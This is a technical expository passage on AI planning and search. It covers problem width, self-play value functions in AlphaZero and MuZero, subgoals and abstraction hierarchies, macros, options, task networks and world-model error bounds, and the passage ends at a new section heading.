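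The round needed to solve a problem is at most the problem's *width*, which is defined using chains of small sets of facts. The first set in a chain must be true at the outset. Every shortest plan for one set must become a shortest plan for the next when the planner adds a single action, and every shortest plan for the last set must be a shortest plan for the goal. The width is the smallest *w* for which such a chain exists with no more than *w* facts in any set. Getting a buried block onto the table has width 1 because each set in the chain contains a single fact: the arm holds the top block, that block is on the table, the arm holds the next block, and so on down the tower. A taller tower makes the chain longer, but the width is still 1.

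For a single Gripper ball, the second round is always enough. A problem with sixteen balls has 68 facts, which form 2,278 pairs, so the program keeps at most a few thousand states.

To see how common this is, Lipovetzky and Geffner split competition problems into 37,921 problems with one goal fact each. Averaged over the 37 problem types, 37% needed only the first round, 51% needed the second, and fewer than 12% needed more. Iterated Width solved 34,627 of the problems, ordinary breadth-first search solved 8,762, and a greedy search guided by a heuristic solved 34,849.

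Width can grow large when many facts must be true at the same time. Carrying all 16 balls has a much larger width than carrying one, so the program achieves the goals one after another. Overall, it solved 819 of 1,150 full problems this way, against 789 for the greedy search. But on Sokoban it solved only 3 of 30, while the greedy search solved 23. A program that commits to each goal as soon as it reaches it can push a box into a corner and get stuck.

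### Value functions in games

Game programs cannot search to the end of a long game, so they stop early and estimate the outcome. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this idea to Claude Shannon and Arthur Samuel in the 1950s. Their designs searched to a fixed depth and then scored each position with an *evaluation function*, based on features such as piece advantage and mobility. Such a function, now called a *value function*, estimates the expected outcome from a position. Samuel's function needed dozens of adjustable weights, whereas a complete table of values would have had about $10^{20}$ entries.

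AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned its value function by playing against itself. As *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) explains, its neural network has two outputs: a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each move, and a *value*, which predicts the result. *Monte Carlo tree search* combines them. Starting from the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score

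$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)},$$

where *Q* is the average value found so far after move *a*, *P* is the network's probability for the move, $N(s)$ and $N(s,a)$ count visits to the position and to the move, and *c* controls how much the program explores. When it reaches a position that isn't in its tree, the network evaluates that position, and the program updates the averages along the path. In terms of $b^d$, the policy lowers the effective *b* by steering the search away from poor moves, and the value lowers *d* by replacing the rest of the game with one number.

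Training then uses the search to improve the network. The policy learns to predict which moves the search visited most, and the value function learns to predict who won. Each round of training makes the next search stronger, so computation during training can replace computation during play.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how training trades off against search in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9. On the largest board, training ten times as much reduced the search needed for the same strength by a factor of about fifteen, until the program hardly searched at all. Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training, because search only has to deal with the current position, while training has to prepare for every position.

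His other main result was that the computation needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold with each increase in board size. Going from 8-by-8 to 9-by-9 adds 17 cells, which multiplies the number of ways to fill the board with black, white and empty cells by about 129 million. Learned judgement saves a great deal of computation in Hex, but the amount needed still multiplies as the game gets longer.

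Some more recent chess programs play well without any search. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network trained on games in which an earlier network had searched 600 positions per move. Playing its top-ranked moves without search, the new network earned a rating of 2374 in a tournament between programs. Evaluating the position after every legal move raised the rating to 2466 but took about twenty times as much computation. Such ratings depend heavily on the opponents. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, note that one earlier searchless program scored 2895 against people in online blitz and 2299 against other programs.

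Networks that play chess without search remain weak at long forced sequences. Miłosz and colleagues report that the strongest such network solved 93.9% of a general set of puzzles but only 77% of those requiring a forced checkmate in four moves. Further training through self-play raised its score on the checkmate puzzles to 81%. A copy trained on puzzles alone improved most at tactics but lost about 260 rating points in actual play.

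When search is added to a fixed network, the first simulations help most. *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a learned value function guided a language model's tree search on competition mathematics. Accuracy rose from about 30% with one simulation to about 56% with 128, and much of the gain came within the first 16.

### Why no fixed lookahead is always enough

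A program that looks a fixed number of steps ahead, with no estimate of what lies beyond, can miss a reward just one step further away. The sampling planner of Kearns and colleagues could safely stop at a fixed depth because later rewards counted for less. Many tasks don't discount the future, and preparation for them may produce nothing of value until it is complete.

*Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) proves this as a theorem about choosing experiments. A scientist wants to know whether a hidden quantity is 0 or 1. A weak test costs 1 unit and gives the right answer slightly more than half the time. An exact test also costs 1 unit but requires a series of instruments, each needed to build the next, and building them reveals nothing about the answer.

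Suppose the weak test is right 51% of the time and there are three instruments, which cost 3 units each. Building them all and running the exact test costs 10 units. A planner that looks two steps ahead, and ranks actions by the information it expects within those steps, assigns no value to building the first instrument and chooses the weak test every time. It needs about 5,600 tests to reach 99% confidence. A planner that looks four steps ahead would solve this problem but fail if a fourth instrument were added. Hassoon and Dredze prove that for any fixed lookahead and any factor, there is a task of this kind on which the planner spends at least that many times the optimal cost.

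In Hassoon and Dredze's simulations, with 11 available actions, each extra step of exhaustive lookahead multiplied the work almost twelvefold. They instead use a cost-to-go estimate, which is a heuristic in the same sense as in A*. It adds the cost of the lowest-cost set of missing instruments to the estimated cost of the measurements that would follow, and compares this total with the cost of testing directly. Like FF's estimate, it comes from a simplified problem, in which building always succeeds and each experiment gives its most decisive result. The planner evaluates only about as many candidates as there are actions, however long the chain of instruments is. It reached the goal in all 100 simulated worlds at an average cost of 9.2, while a planner that maximised immediate information reached it in none within a budget of 30. Without the instrument term, Hassoon and Dredze's planner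 never built anything and failed every time.

Random sampling of long action sequences also solved these tasks, but it took 100 to 1,000 times as much work per decision, and the work increased with the chain's length. Both methods had a correct map of which instruments unlock which measurements. Hassoon and Dredze designed the tasks to expose the failure and don't claim that real research often looks like this. Their theorem also doesn't cover planners that value future capabilities in themselves, as a learned value function might. Even with the map, finding the cheapest set of instruments is easy for a simple chain but can be NP-hard when instruments have several prerequisites each.

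## When do subgoals turn exponential search into linear search?

A *subgoal* is an intermediate state, such as arriving at the airport, that the planner reaches and then searches onward from. It divides one long search into smaller ones. A lock that clicks at each correct digit is quick to open for the same reason, because you can find the digits one at a time.

### Dividing a plan at known subgoals

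Suppose a plan has *d* steps with *b* options at each, and the planner already knows subgoals that divide it into segments of *k* steps. Searching one segment costs about $b^k$, and there are $d/k$ segments, so the total is

$$\frac{d}{k} \cdot b^k \quad \text{instead of} \quad b^d.$$

A wedding trip with 20 steps and 10 options at each has $10^{20}$ possible sequences, which would take about 3,200 years to search at a billion per second. If subgoals split the trip into five segments of four steps, the search covers only $5 \times 10^4 = 50{,}000$ sequences and takes a twentieth of a millisecond. A 40-step trip with the same spacing requires 100,000 sequences. With $b$ options per step and $k$ steps per segment, each segment has $b^k$ sequences. That number stays constant as the trip gets longer, so the total grows linearly.

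Search time depends heavily on how the subgoals are spaced. If the first subgoal is 16 steps away and the others follow at intervals of one step, the search covers slightly more than $10^{16}$ sequences, almost all of them in the first segment, and takes 116 days.

### Finding subgoals with a simpler problem

Planners usually have to find their own subgoals. One way is *abstraction*, which means solving a simplified version of the problem first. The traveller might ignore timetables and seat availability and plan to fly to the capital, take a train to the town and then take a taxi. The states along this abstract plan become subgoals, and the planner then fills in the detailed actions between them, a stage called *refinement*.

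Korf in 1987 and Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, showed that abstraction can reduce an exponential search to a linear one under ideal conditions. Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, give a short derivation. With a single abstract level, the best arrangement is an abstract plan of $\sqrt{d}$ steps, each of which expands into $\sqrt{d}$ detailed ones. The planner then does one abstract search and $\sqrt{d}$ detailed searches, all of the same length:

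$$(\sqrt{d} + 1) \cdot b^{\sqrt{d}}.$$

A 16-step plan needs one abstract search of four steps and four detailed searches of four steps each, which is again 50,000 sequences in total. Finding a 100-step plan takes about two minutes, but finding a 400-step plan takes 67,000 years because longer plans have longer segments.

Adding more levels keeps the segments short. The most abstract plan has *k* steps, the next has $k^2$, and so on until the plan has *d* steps, which takes $\log_k d$ levels. The top level needs one search, the next needs *k*, the next $k^2$, so the total is

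$$(1 + k + k^2 + \dots + d/k) \cdot b^k = \frac{d-1}{k-1} \cdot b^k.$$

With ten options at each step and segments of four steps, a plan of 1,024 steps needs five levels and 341 short searches, for a total of 3.4 million sequences. Doubling the plan's length, *d*, roughly doubles the work.

If separate computers refine the segments at each level simultaneously, the elapsed time depends only on the number of levels, so it grows with the logarithm of the plan's length. Montgomery and Durfee tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with simulated parallel computers. One computer using abstraction took time proportional to the length of the solution, and the parallel version took time proportional to the logarithm of that length.

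Subgoals save less work when the search without them would not have explored everything anyway. *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi* (Knoblock, 1990) found an exponential reduction in search compared with breadth-first search, but a smaller reduction compared with depth-first search, where the size of the reduction depended on how much backtracking the puzzle required.

The linear result also depends on strong assumptions. The segments must be about equally long, the number of levels must grow with the plan, and the final plan must be at most a constant factor longer than the shortest one. The planner must never have to backtrack from one segment into another or return to a more abstract level. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* acknowledges that such conditions would be difficult to guarantee in general.

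### When the planner has to guess the subgoals

The 50,000 figure for the wedding trip is based on one known subgoal at the end of each segment. Suppose instead that the traveller has 100 candidates for each of the four intermediate subgoals, such as 100 towns that might be good places to change trains. The planner must search four steps ahead from the starting point and from every candidate, which makes 401 searches of 10,000 sequences each, or about four million sequences in total. This is 80 times as much work, but still very little.

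Without information about which states are useful, a planner has to treat every state it can reach as a candidate subgoal. There may be $10^4$ after four steps, $10^8$ after eight, $10^{12}$ after twelve and $10^{16}$ after sixteen. Searching four steps ahead from each of these takes the total back to about $10^{20}$. Dividing the plan then saves nothing, because the saving comes entirely from information about which intermediate states to ignore.

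### When an abstract plan cannot be refined

An abstract plan leaves out details, and one of them may make the plan impossible. The traveller who plans to take the train from the capital may find every seat taken and have to return to the abstract level to choose another route. A hierarchy has the *downward refinement property* if every abstract plan has a detailed version whenever the problem has a solution, so the planner never has to return to the abstract level.

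Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, calculated what happens without this property. In their model, each plan can be refined to the next level with probability *p*, and each has *B* possible refinements. When *p* is 1, the planner's work grows linearly with the length of the plan. It also grows linearly when *p* is below 1/*B*, because bad plans fail almost immediately. For values of *p* between 1/*B* and 1, the planner can fill in several levels of detail before a bad plan fails, and the work grows by a factor of about *pB* with each added level. For example, if *B* is 10 and *p* is 0.5, each added level multiplies the work by about five.

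This calculation seems to overstate the amount of search because it gives a plan that is bound to fail the same chance of passing the next level as any other plan. With ten refinements and an even chance for each, nearly every such plan would fail at its next refinement. But Bacchus and Yang's experiments with two hierarchical planners showed the same trend as the model. Abstraction made the planners more efficient only when most abstract plans could be refined, and it sometimes made them slower when many could not. Very low values of *p* were rarely useful in practice, since most abstract plans have many possible refinements and *p* would have to be tiny to help.

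### When one subgoal undoes another

The standard example of conflicting subgoals is the *Sussman anomaly*. Blocks A and B are on the table, and block C is on A. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C.

A planner might treat "A on B" and "B on C" as two separate subgoals. If it starts with A on B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to put B on C, which undoes the first subgoal. If it starts with B on C, it needs only one move, but A is then at the bottom of the pile, and the planner has to take B off C again to reach it. The shortest plan has three moves and switches between the subgoals. It moves C to the table to start on the first, puts B on C to complete the second, and then puts A on B to finish the first.

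Choosing different subgoals solves the problem. If the planner clears A, then puts B on C, then puts A on B, no step undoes an earlier one. Subgoals are called *serializable* if a planner can achieve them in some order without undoing any of them. Sokoban's subgoals often aren't serializable, which is why Iterated Width did so badly on the game in the previous section.

According to Bacchus and Yang, if *r* segments of *k* steps affect one another, the planner has to solve them all at once, which means searching about $b^{rk}$ sequences. In the 20-step trip, two interacting segments require searching $10^8$ sequences instead of 20,000. If all five interact, the number is $10^{20}$ again.

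### When valid segments do not join

Each segment of a plan can be possible on its own without fitting together with the others. *Compositional Diffusion with Guided Search for Long-Horizon Planning* (Mishra, He and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in *diffusion models*, neural networks that produce a plan by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Recordings of long tasks are expensive, so researchers train a network on recordings of short tasks and join its outputs into a longer plan.

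Their illustration has a start, a goal and five points in between, each with an upper and a lower version. One route goes through all the upper versions and another through all the lower ones, with no way to cross between them. Only two of the $2^5 = 32$ combinations of upper and lower are therefore coherent plans. With *H* points there are $2^H$ combinations and still only two coherent plans. At 20 points, a planner that chose upper or lower at random for each point would succeed about once in 524,000 attempts.

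Simple methods of joining segments make this worse by averaging the segments where they disagree. If one segment goes north around a lake and the next goes south, the averaged path crosses the lake.

Mishra and colleagues' program keeps a batch of candidate plans instead. At each stage of noise removal, it repeatedly adds some noise back and removes it, so that information from one segment can reach distant ones. It then discards candidates that contain an implausible segment. The program matched an oracle baseline on seven robot manipulation tasks. In other tests, it learned from movements of up to four seconds and composed plans of up to ten seconds.

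A program could solve this example without trying all $2^H$ combinations. Whether two neighbouring points fit together does not depend on the rest of the route, so the program could check the four possible pairings at each join and reuse the results, as in dynamic programming. For 20 points, that takes 80 checks instead of a million combinations. A robot arm's possible positions are continuous, though, so a program cannot list them all.

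### When the order of details makes plans longer

Even when every abstract plan can be refined, abstraction can make planning exponentially slower. *Planning with Abstraction Hierarchies can be Exponentially Less Efficient* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 1995) proves this with a problem that works like a column of paired switches. All the switches are initially off, and the goal is to turn on the top two. The bottom two can be flipped freely. In each pair above them, the left switch can be flipped only when both switches directly below it are on, and the right switch only when both are off.

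To do this efficiently, the planner flips the top right switch first, while the pair below is still off. It then turns that pair on by the same method and flips the top left switch. Each pair adds two flips, so ten pairs take 20 flips.

If the planner flips the top left switch first, it has to turn the pair below on and then off again before it can flip the right one. Each of those changes requires two changes to the next pair down, and so on. For *n* switches, the number of flips is

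$$L_n = 2 + 2L_{n-2}, \qquad L_2 = 2, \qquad \text{so} \quad L_n = 2^{n/2+1} - 2.$$

Ten pairs now take 2,046 flips, and twenty pairs take over two million instead of 40.

The hierarchy determines which of these plans the planner finds. The most abstract problem contains one of the top switches, and each level below adds another switch. The planner keeps its chosen actions in order and only inserts new ones, so a bad choice at the top affects every level below. Both hierarchies have the downward refinement property, so the planner never has to backtrack between levels. But the bad hierarchy violates the condition that the final plan should be close to the shortest length. Bäckström and Jonsson show that an ordinary planner with a simple heuristic and no abstraction solves the problem in polynomial time.

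### Macro-actions

A *macro-action*, or macro, is a sequence of actions that the planner treats as a single step. For example, the thirty clicks it takes to book a flight could be one macro. *Macro-Operators* (Korf, 1985) uses macros for problems whose subgoals are not serializable, such as Rubik's Cube. Once some pieces of the cube are in place, almost any turn moves them out again, but a suitable sequence of turns can move another piece into place and return the solved ones to their places. With these sequences as macros, the program can solve the cube one piece at a time.

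Macros reduce the number of decisions but increase the number of options at each one. Suppose a planner has *b* ordinary actions and adds *m* macros of *k* steps each. If the whole plan consists of macros, exhaustive search costs about

$$(b + m)^{d/k} \quad \text{instead of} \quad b^d.$$

With 10 ordinary actions and no macros, a planner looking for a 20-step plan has $10^{20}$ sequences to search. Adding 90 four-step macros gives it 100 options at each decision. If five macros make up the whole plan, the search shrinks to $100^5 = 10^{10}$ sequences, but if none of them helps, the planner still has 20 decisions to make and the search grows to $10^{40}$. If three macros fit into the plan, they replace 12 steps and leave 11 decisions, or $10^{22}$ sequences, which is still more than without macros. Macros reduce the search only when at least four of them fit.

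Part of the extra work is redundant, since a macro leads to the same state as the separate actions it contains. In *Speeding Up Problem Solving by Abstraction*, Holte, Mkadmi and colleagues blame this redundancy for the *utility problem*, the tendency of added macros to slow a search down. A program can avoid some of the redundant work by remembering the states it has visited, but this uses more memory.

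Macros can also contain other macros. If the first macro repeats an action twice, the second repeats the first macro twice, and so on, then 30 short definitions describe a plan of more than a billion steps. Bäckström, Jonsson and Jonsson explain in *Macros, Reactive Plans and Compact Representations* that a program can efficiently look up any single action in such a plan without writing out the rest. Nested macros work when a plan repeats itself in a regular way, but Bäckström and Jonsson proved in other work that not every exponentially long plan has a compact description.

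### Options

A macro is a fixed list of actions, so it has the same weakness as a fixed plan when those actions have uncertain effects. For the grid robot from the first section, a four-step macro goes entirely as intended only 24% of the time.

In 1999, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced a more flexible kind of macro for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), which they called an *option*. An option has three parts: the states where it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule that gives the probability of stopping in each state. A robot's option for leaving a room might be available anywhere in the room, choose each move based on the robot's current position, and stop at the door. If the robot slips sideways, it corrects its course.

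A planner can use options in value iteration almost as if they were single actions. The recurrence stays the same, except that each reward is the total reward expected while the option runs, and each probability is the chance that the option stops in a given state. Each pass covers a whole option instead of one move, so in Sutton, Precup and Singh's example of four rooms joined by narrow passages, information about the goal spreads from room to room instead of square to square.

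The planner must obtain a good policy for each option and a prediction of where the option will end and what reward it will bring. If the planner can use only the options, it may also miss a better route that none of them follows. Keeping the ordinary moves available avoids this but gives the planner more choices to evaluate in every state.

### Hierarchical task networks

People who know a task well can give the planner instructions for breaking it down. In a *hierarchical task network*, these instructions are called *methods*, and each one divides a task into smaller tasks. "Get to the wedding" might have one method for flying, with subtasks for booking a ticket, reaching the airport, taking the flight and getting to the venue. Another method might use trains. The planner chooses methods until only ordinary actions remain.

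Good methods leave few plans to consider. Suppose the trip has three methods with four subtasks each, and every subtask has three methods with four actions each. That allows $3 \times 3^4 = 243$ plans of 16 steps, compared with $10^{16}$ sequences when there are ten options at every step. However, the planner can only find plans that its methods allow, so it will never find a route by ferry if no method includes ferries.

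In the 1990s, Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved that no algorithm can always decide whether a task network has a valid plan. Ordinary STRIPS planning has a finite number of states, so a program can always settle the question eventually. Task networks lack this guarantee because a task can include itself and the planner can interleave the steps of different tasks.

The proof relies on the observation, noted by Bäckström and colleagues, that a task network is effectively a grammar whose sentences are plans. Erol, Hendler and Nau represented two grammars as two tasks and made each action in one depend on a matching action in the other. A valid plan exists only if the grammars share a sentence, and computer scientists already knew that no algorithm can decide this for every pair of grammars. An algorithm can decide whether a valid plan exists if no task can contain itself or if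 all subtasks follow a fixed order, but it can still take exponential time.

### Who pays for finding the decomposition?

The linear formula leaves out the work of finding good subgoals, macros or methods. A person usually does this work for a hierarchical task network. Programs can look for a decomposition, but their success often depends on how the problem is described. Holte and colleagues report that ALPINE, Knoblock's program for building abstraction hierarchies, finds useful ones for some descriptions of the Tower of Hanoi and fails completely on others. It finds no abstraction for the standard description of stacking blocks.

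ALPINE's rules also allow both the good switch hierarchy and the bad one, so they provide no way to choose between them. Bäckström and Jonsson prove that choosing the allowed hierarchy that permits the shortest plan is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even guarantee a plan within a constant factor of the shortest.

A decomposition does not have to be the best one to be useful. Holte and colleagues' method groups nearby states together and works on any map that fits in memory. On a road map of Pittsburgh, it needed almost 30 times less search than breadth-first search, and its routes were at most 33% longer than the shortest ones. This saving is much smaller than in the ideal formula, but the method needs no expert to choose the subgoals.

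The effort is also easier to justify when many problems can share the result. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write one set of rules for each type of problem, such as Gripper or Sokoban. The rules select actions directly where any permitted choice is safe and mark the points where the planner may have to try several possibilities, but they do not list subgoals. A second language-model agent looked for tasks on which the rules failed, and the first agent revised the rules.

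Drexler and colleagues prove that if rules of this kind pass a certain test for termination, the length of every run is at most polynomial in the number of objects. The test checks for measures of progress, such as a count that some rule lowers and no rule raises. A depth-first search can therefore follow the rules without storing visited states, using only polynomial memory even when the state space is exponentially large.

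The running time can still be exponential in the number of real choices, meaning points with more than one possibility to try. If there are at most *c* of these in a run, with at most *w* possibilities at each, the search may have to examine

$$1 + w + w^2 + \dots + w^c$$

sequences of choices. The number of ordinary steps between the choices adds only polynomial work.

For Gripper, the language model found four rules with no such choices in about four minutes, which cost an estimated $1.19. For one set of Sokoban tasks, learning took 11 hours and cost about $48. The successful runs on the training tasks contained up to seven real choices with up to seven possibilities each, which allows 960,800 sequences. With the learned rules, the planner solved 1,709 of 1,890 test tasks across all the problem types, more than any of the three planners it was compared with. Most took less than a second.

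The same theorem implies that such rules cannot solve the Tower of Hanoi for every number of discs, because its plans are exponentially long. Nor can they solve every Sokoban puzzle, unless NP = PSPACE. On problem types where deciding whether a plan exists is NP-hard, the number of real choices must grow with the size of the task, unless P = NP. In Freecell, a solitaire card game, a successful run on the training tasks contained up to 1,072 real choices.

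## What does a model of the world add, and how far ahead can it be trusted?

Most of the search programs described so far were given the effects of actions, either by the rules of a game or by a list of preconditions and effects. Outside games and puzzles, a planner usually has to predict these effects with a *world model*, and the predictions may be wrong. A world model can be as simple as a railway timetable, or it can be a neural network that predicts what a robot's camera will show after a given motor command.

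### What a world model makes possible

A timetable lets the wedding traveller compare a dozen routes in an evening without boarding a train. Trying each route for real would take a day and a train fare, and a traveller who missed the ceremony would not get a second chance. The timetable is also useful for the next trip, whereas someone who has memorised only the best route to the wedding has to start again when the destination changes.

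Learned models can be reused in the same way. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) train world models on recorded movements, without any reward or goal. To set a task, they give the planner a picture of the desired situation, and it searches for actions whose predicted outcome resembles the picture. They can set a new task by changing the picture, without retraining the model.

An agent with a perfect model of the world still has to search for a good plan. The rules of chess are a perfect model of chess, yet nobody has solved the game. A learned model can make the search slower, because each prediction by a neural network takes far more computation than applying a rule.

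### How errors grow with the horizon

Suppose a robot earns one point for every step it spends on a ledge. The ledge is perfectly safe, but the robot's model predicts a 1% chance of falling off at each step, after which the robot would earn nothing more.

| Steps | Points the robot earns | Points the model predicts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 20 | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 33.1 | 6.9 |
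| 100 | 100 | 63.4 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

At first, doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the error. After *t* steps, the model has moved about *t*% of the probability off the ledge, so its estimate of the point earned at that step is too low by about *t*/100. With an error of $\varepsilon$ per step, these shortfalls add up to about $\varepsilon H^2/2$ over *H* steps.

Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a general version in 2002, known as the *simulation lemma*. It applies to tasks in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor $\gamma$. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ then acts as an effective horizon, so a discount of 1% per step gives a horizon of about 100 steps. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon_R$ be the model's largest error about an immediate reward. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be its largest error about what comes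 next, found by adding up the errors in the probabilities of all the next states. For any policy, the value *V* in the real world and the value $\hat V$ in the model then satisfy

$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

On the ledge, $\varepsilon_T$ is 0.02, because the model's probability of staying is 0.01 too low and its probability of falling is 0.01 too high. A mistake about a reward affects only the step where it occurs, so the first term grows in proportion to the horizon. The second term grows with the square of the horizon because a mistake about the next state also affects every later step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore calls errors about rewards less severe.

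The quadratic growth cannot continue indefinitely. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the lemma allows an error of 9,990 points on the ledge, although nobody can earn more than 1,000. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual proof lets the model misplace more probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all there is. They instead track the share of probability on which the model and the world still agree. This share is at least $(1-\varepsilon_T/2)^t$ after *t* steps, which leads to

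$$|V - \hat V| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}.$$

The ledge is a version of the two-state example used to prove that no smaller bound is possible. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the new bound gives an error of 909 points out of 1,000. So the quadratic rule is a good approximation while the horizon is much shorter than $1/\varepsilon$, which is 100 steps on the ledge. At horizons far longer than that, the model's prediction may be nearly worthless.

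A planner that chooses the policy with the highest score in the model can lose up to twice this error, because the model's score may be too high for that policy and too low for the truly best one.

These are worst cases, and the model of the ledge errs in the same direction at every step, whereas real errors can partly cancel. The lemma also compares probabilities and ignores distances, so by its measure a model that always places the robot a millimetre too far left is completely wrong. The effect of an error like that depends on whether the world shrinks small differences, as when a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl, or magnifies them, as in a chaotic system.

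A low average error on recorded data guarantees less than a low worst-case error, which the lemma uses. The survey describes a second version of the lemma that uses the average error, with an extra term for how much the evaluated policy differs from the one that collected the data. A planner that searches for something better than past behaviour makes this term larger.

### Why a poor model favours a shorter planning depth

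A planner that looks less far ahead ignores some real consequences, but it also ignores some that exist only in its model. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) shows that a shorter horizon can lead to better plans even when computation is unlimited.

"The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy" distinguishes the discount factor used to judge the result, $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, from a possibly lower one, $\gamma$, that the planner uses with its model. If $\gamma$ is zero, only immediate rewards count, and (barring ties) the same policy is best whatever the actions lead to. As $\gamma$ rises, more policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. In a problem with ten states and two actions, the number of such policies grows from one to at least 256 out of a possible 1,024. With little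 data, a mediocre policy among these is likely to look best by luck, just as the top fund manager in a single month was probably lucky. This is *overfitting*, in which a flexible model fits accidents of the data.

Suppose the planner has tried each action *n* times in each state and knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it loses no more than

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)} \;+\; \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

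compared with the best policy. Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be best at $\gamma$. The first term is the cost of short-sightedness, which vanishes when $\gamma$ equals $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the cost of trusting the model. It rises with $\gamma$ and falls as data accumulate, so more data justify a longer planning horizon.

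The formula is too loose to use for choosing a horizon. For ten states, two actions, 20 samples of each action in each state, $\gamma_{\text{eval}} = 0.99$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, it allows a loss of more than 170 at 95% confidence, even though no policy can earn more than 100. Simulations give better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size and estimated a model of each from 2, 5, 10 or 20 samples per action and state. As $\gamma$ rose, the chosen policies kept improving when evaluated in the estimated model, but in the real problem they improved and then got worse. The best $\gamma$ was higher when there were more samples.

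*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the number of candidate policies seems to grow gradually with $\gamma$. If it jumped at some value instead, lowering $\gamma$ would be a crude remedy. When the model is accurate, a short horizon saves computation but cannot improve the plan and may make it worse. Jiang, Singh and Tewari relate the size of that loss to the structure of the rewards and transitions in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*.

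### Short rollouts and frequent replanning

A program can learn from a long task without simulating all of it. In 2019, Michael Janner and colleagues proposed starting many short simulations, or *rollouts*, from states the program has actually visited, then learning the policy from the simulated steps. With the 1% per-step error of the ledge example, a five-step rollout misplaces at most about 5% of the probability, wherever in the task it starts. Real experience supplies starting points throughout a 1,000-step task, so the model only has to predict the few steps that would have followed each one if the program had acted differently.

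The right length for a rollout can vary from place to place, since a model may be reliable in an open room and poor near a doorway. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a program that learns how much error accumulates around each state and sets its planning horizon accordingly. It learned good policies more efficiently than the model-based and model-free methods it was compared with.

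A planner can also limit error while it acts by planning several steps ahead, taking only the first step or two, observing where it has ended up, and planning again. Each real observation removes the prediction error accumulated so far. *HaM-World* (2026) tests how far ahead such a planner should look by changing only the planning depth on four simulated control tasks, keeping the trained world models fixed. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, results on one task were still better than at the original setting, but results on the other three fell by between 9% and 86%. Planning also took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long.

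Replanning cannot undo an action already taken. A traveller who buys a non-refundable ticket and then learns that the connection no longer runs can only plan from the new situation. An agent that replans also still needs a value function to estimate what lies beyond the planning depth.

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a learned long-term value to the rewards predicted over the next few steps. On one simulated control task, looking five steps ahead earned substantially more reward than looking one step ahead and triggered the safety override less often. Looking nine steps ahead eventually performed as well as looking five steps ahead.

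### Predicting only what matters for the decision

A model that predicts every pixel of a video game uses computation on clouds and scenery, where mistakes do not affect play. DeepMind's MuZero, which Julian Schrittwieser and colleagues described in 2020, does not predict these details. It encodes the current position as a list of numbers. From that list and a possible action, a network predicts the next list and the immediate reward, and from each list it predicts the value of the position and the probability of each move. Training compares these predictions with the rewards, results and search choices from actual play. The numbers need not contain enough information to redraw the board or the screen.

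MuZero then runs much the same tree search as AlphaZero, but looks ahead with its learned model instead of the game's rules. It matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and also learned Atari video games, for which no convenient list of rules exists. Its model is harder to reuse for a different goal, because a list of numbers trained to predict the score of one game may omit the information that goal depends on.

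A program can go further and predict the final result of each option directly, without simulating anything in between. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) compares the two approaches for a program that must choose among several candidates. Let the final reward lie between 0 and 1. If a simulator has an error of $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}$ at each of *H* steps and the final evaluation has an error of $\varepsilon_{\text{eval}}$, then the predicted value of a candidate can be wrong by up to

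$$\varepsilon_{\text{eval}} + \min\{1,\; H\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}\}.$$

At an error of 1% per step, the simulation term reaches 0.5 after 50 steps and 1 after 100 steps, at which point the bound guarantees nothing. The bound for a direct predictor with error $\varepsilon_w$ has no term that contains *H*.

Direct prediction is still not better in general, because final results may be much harder to learn than single steps. A 100-step attempt contains 100 examples of what an action does but only one final result. In that case $\varepsilon_w$ will be larger for longer tasks, so the formula still depends on the horizon through $\varepsilon_w$, even though the horizon does not appear in it explicitly.

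### Models that jump over many steps

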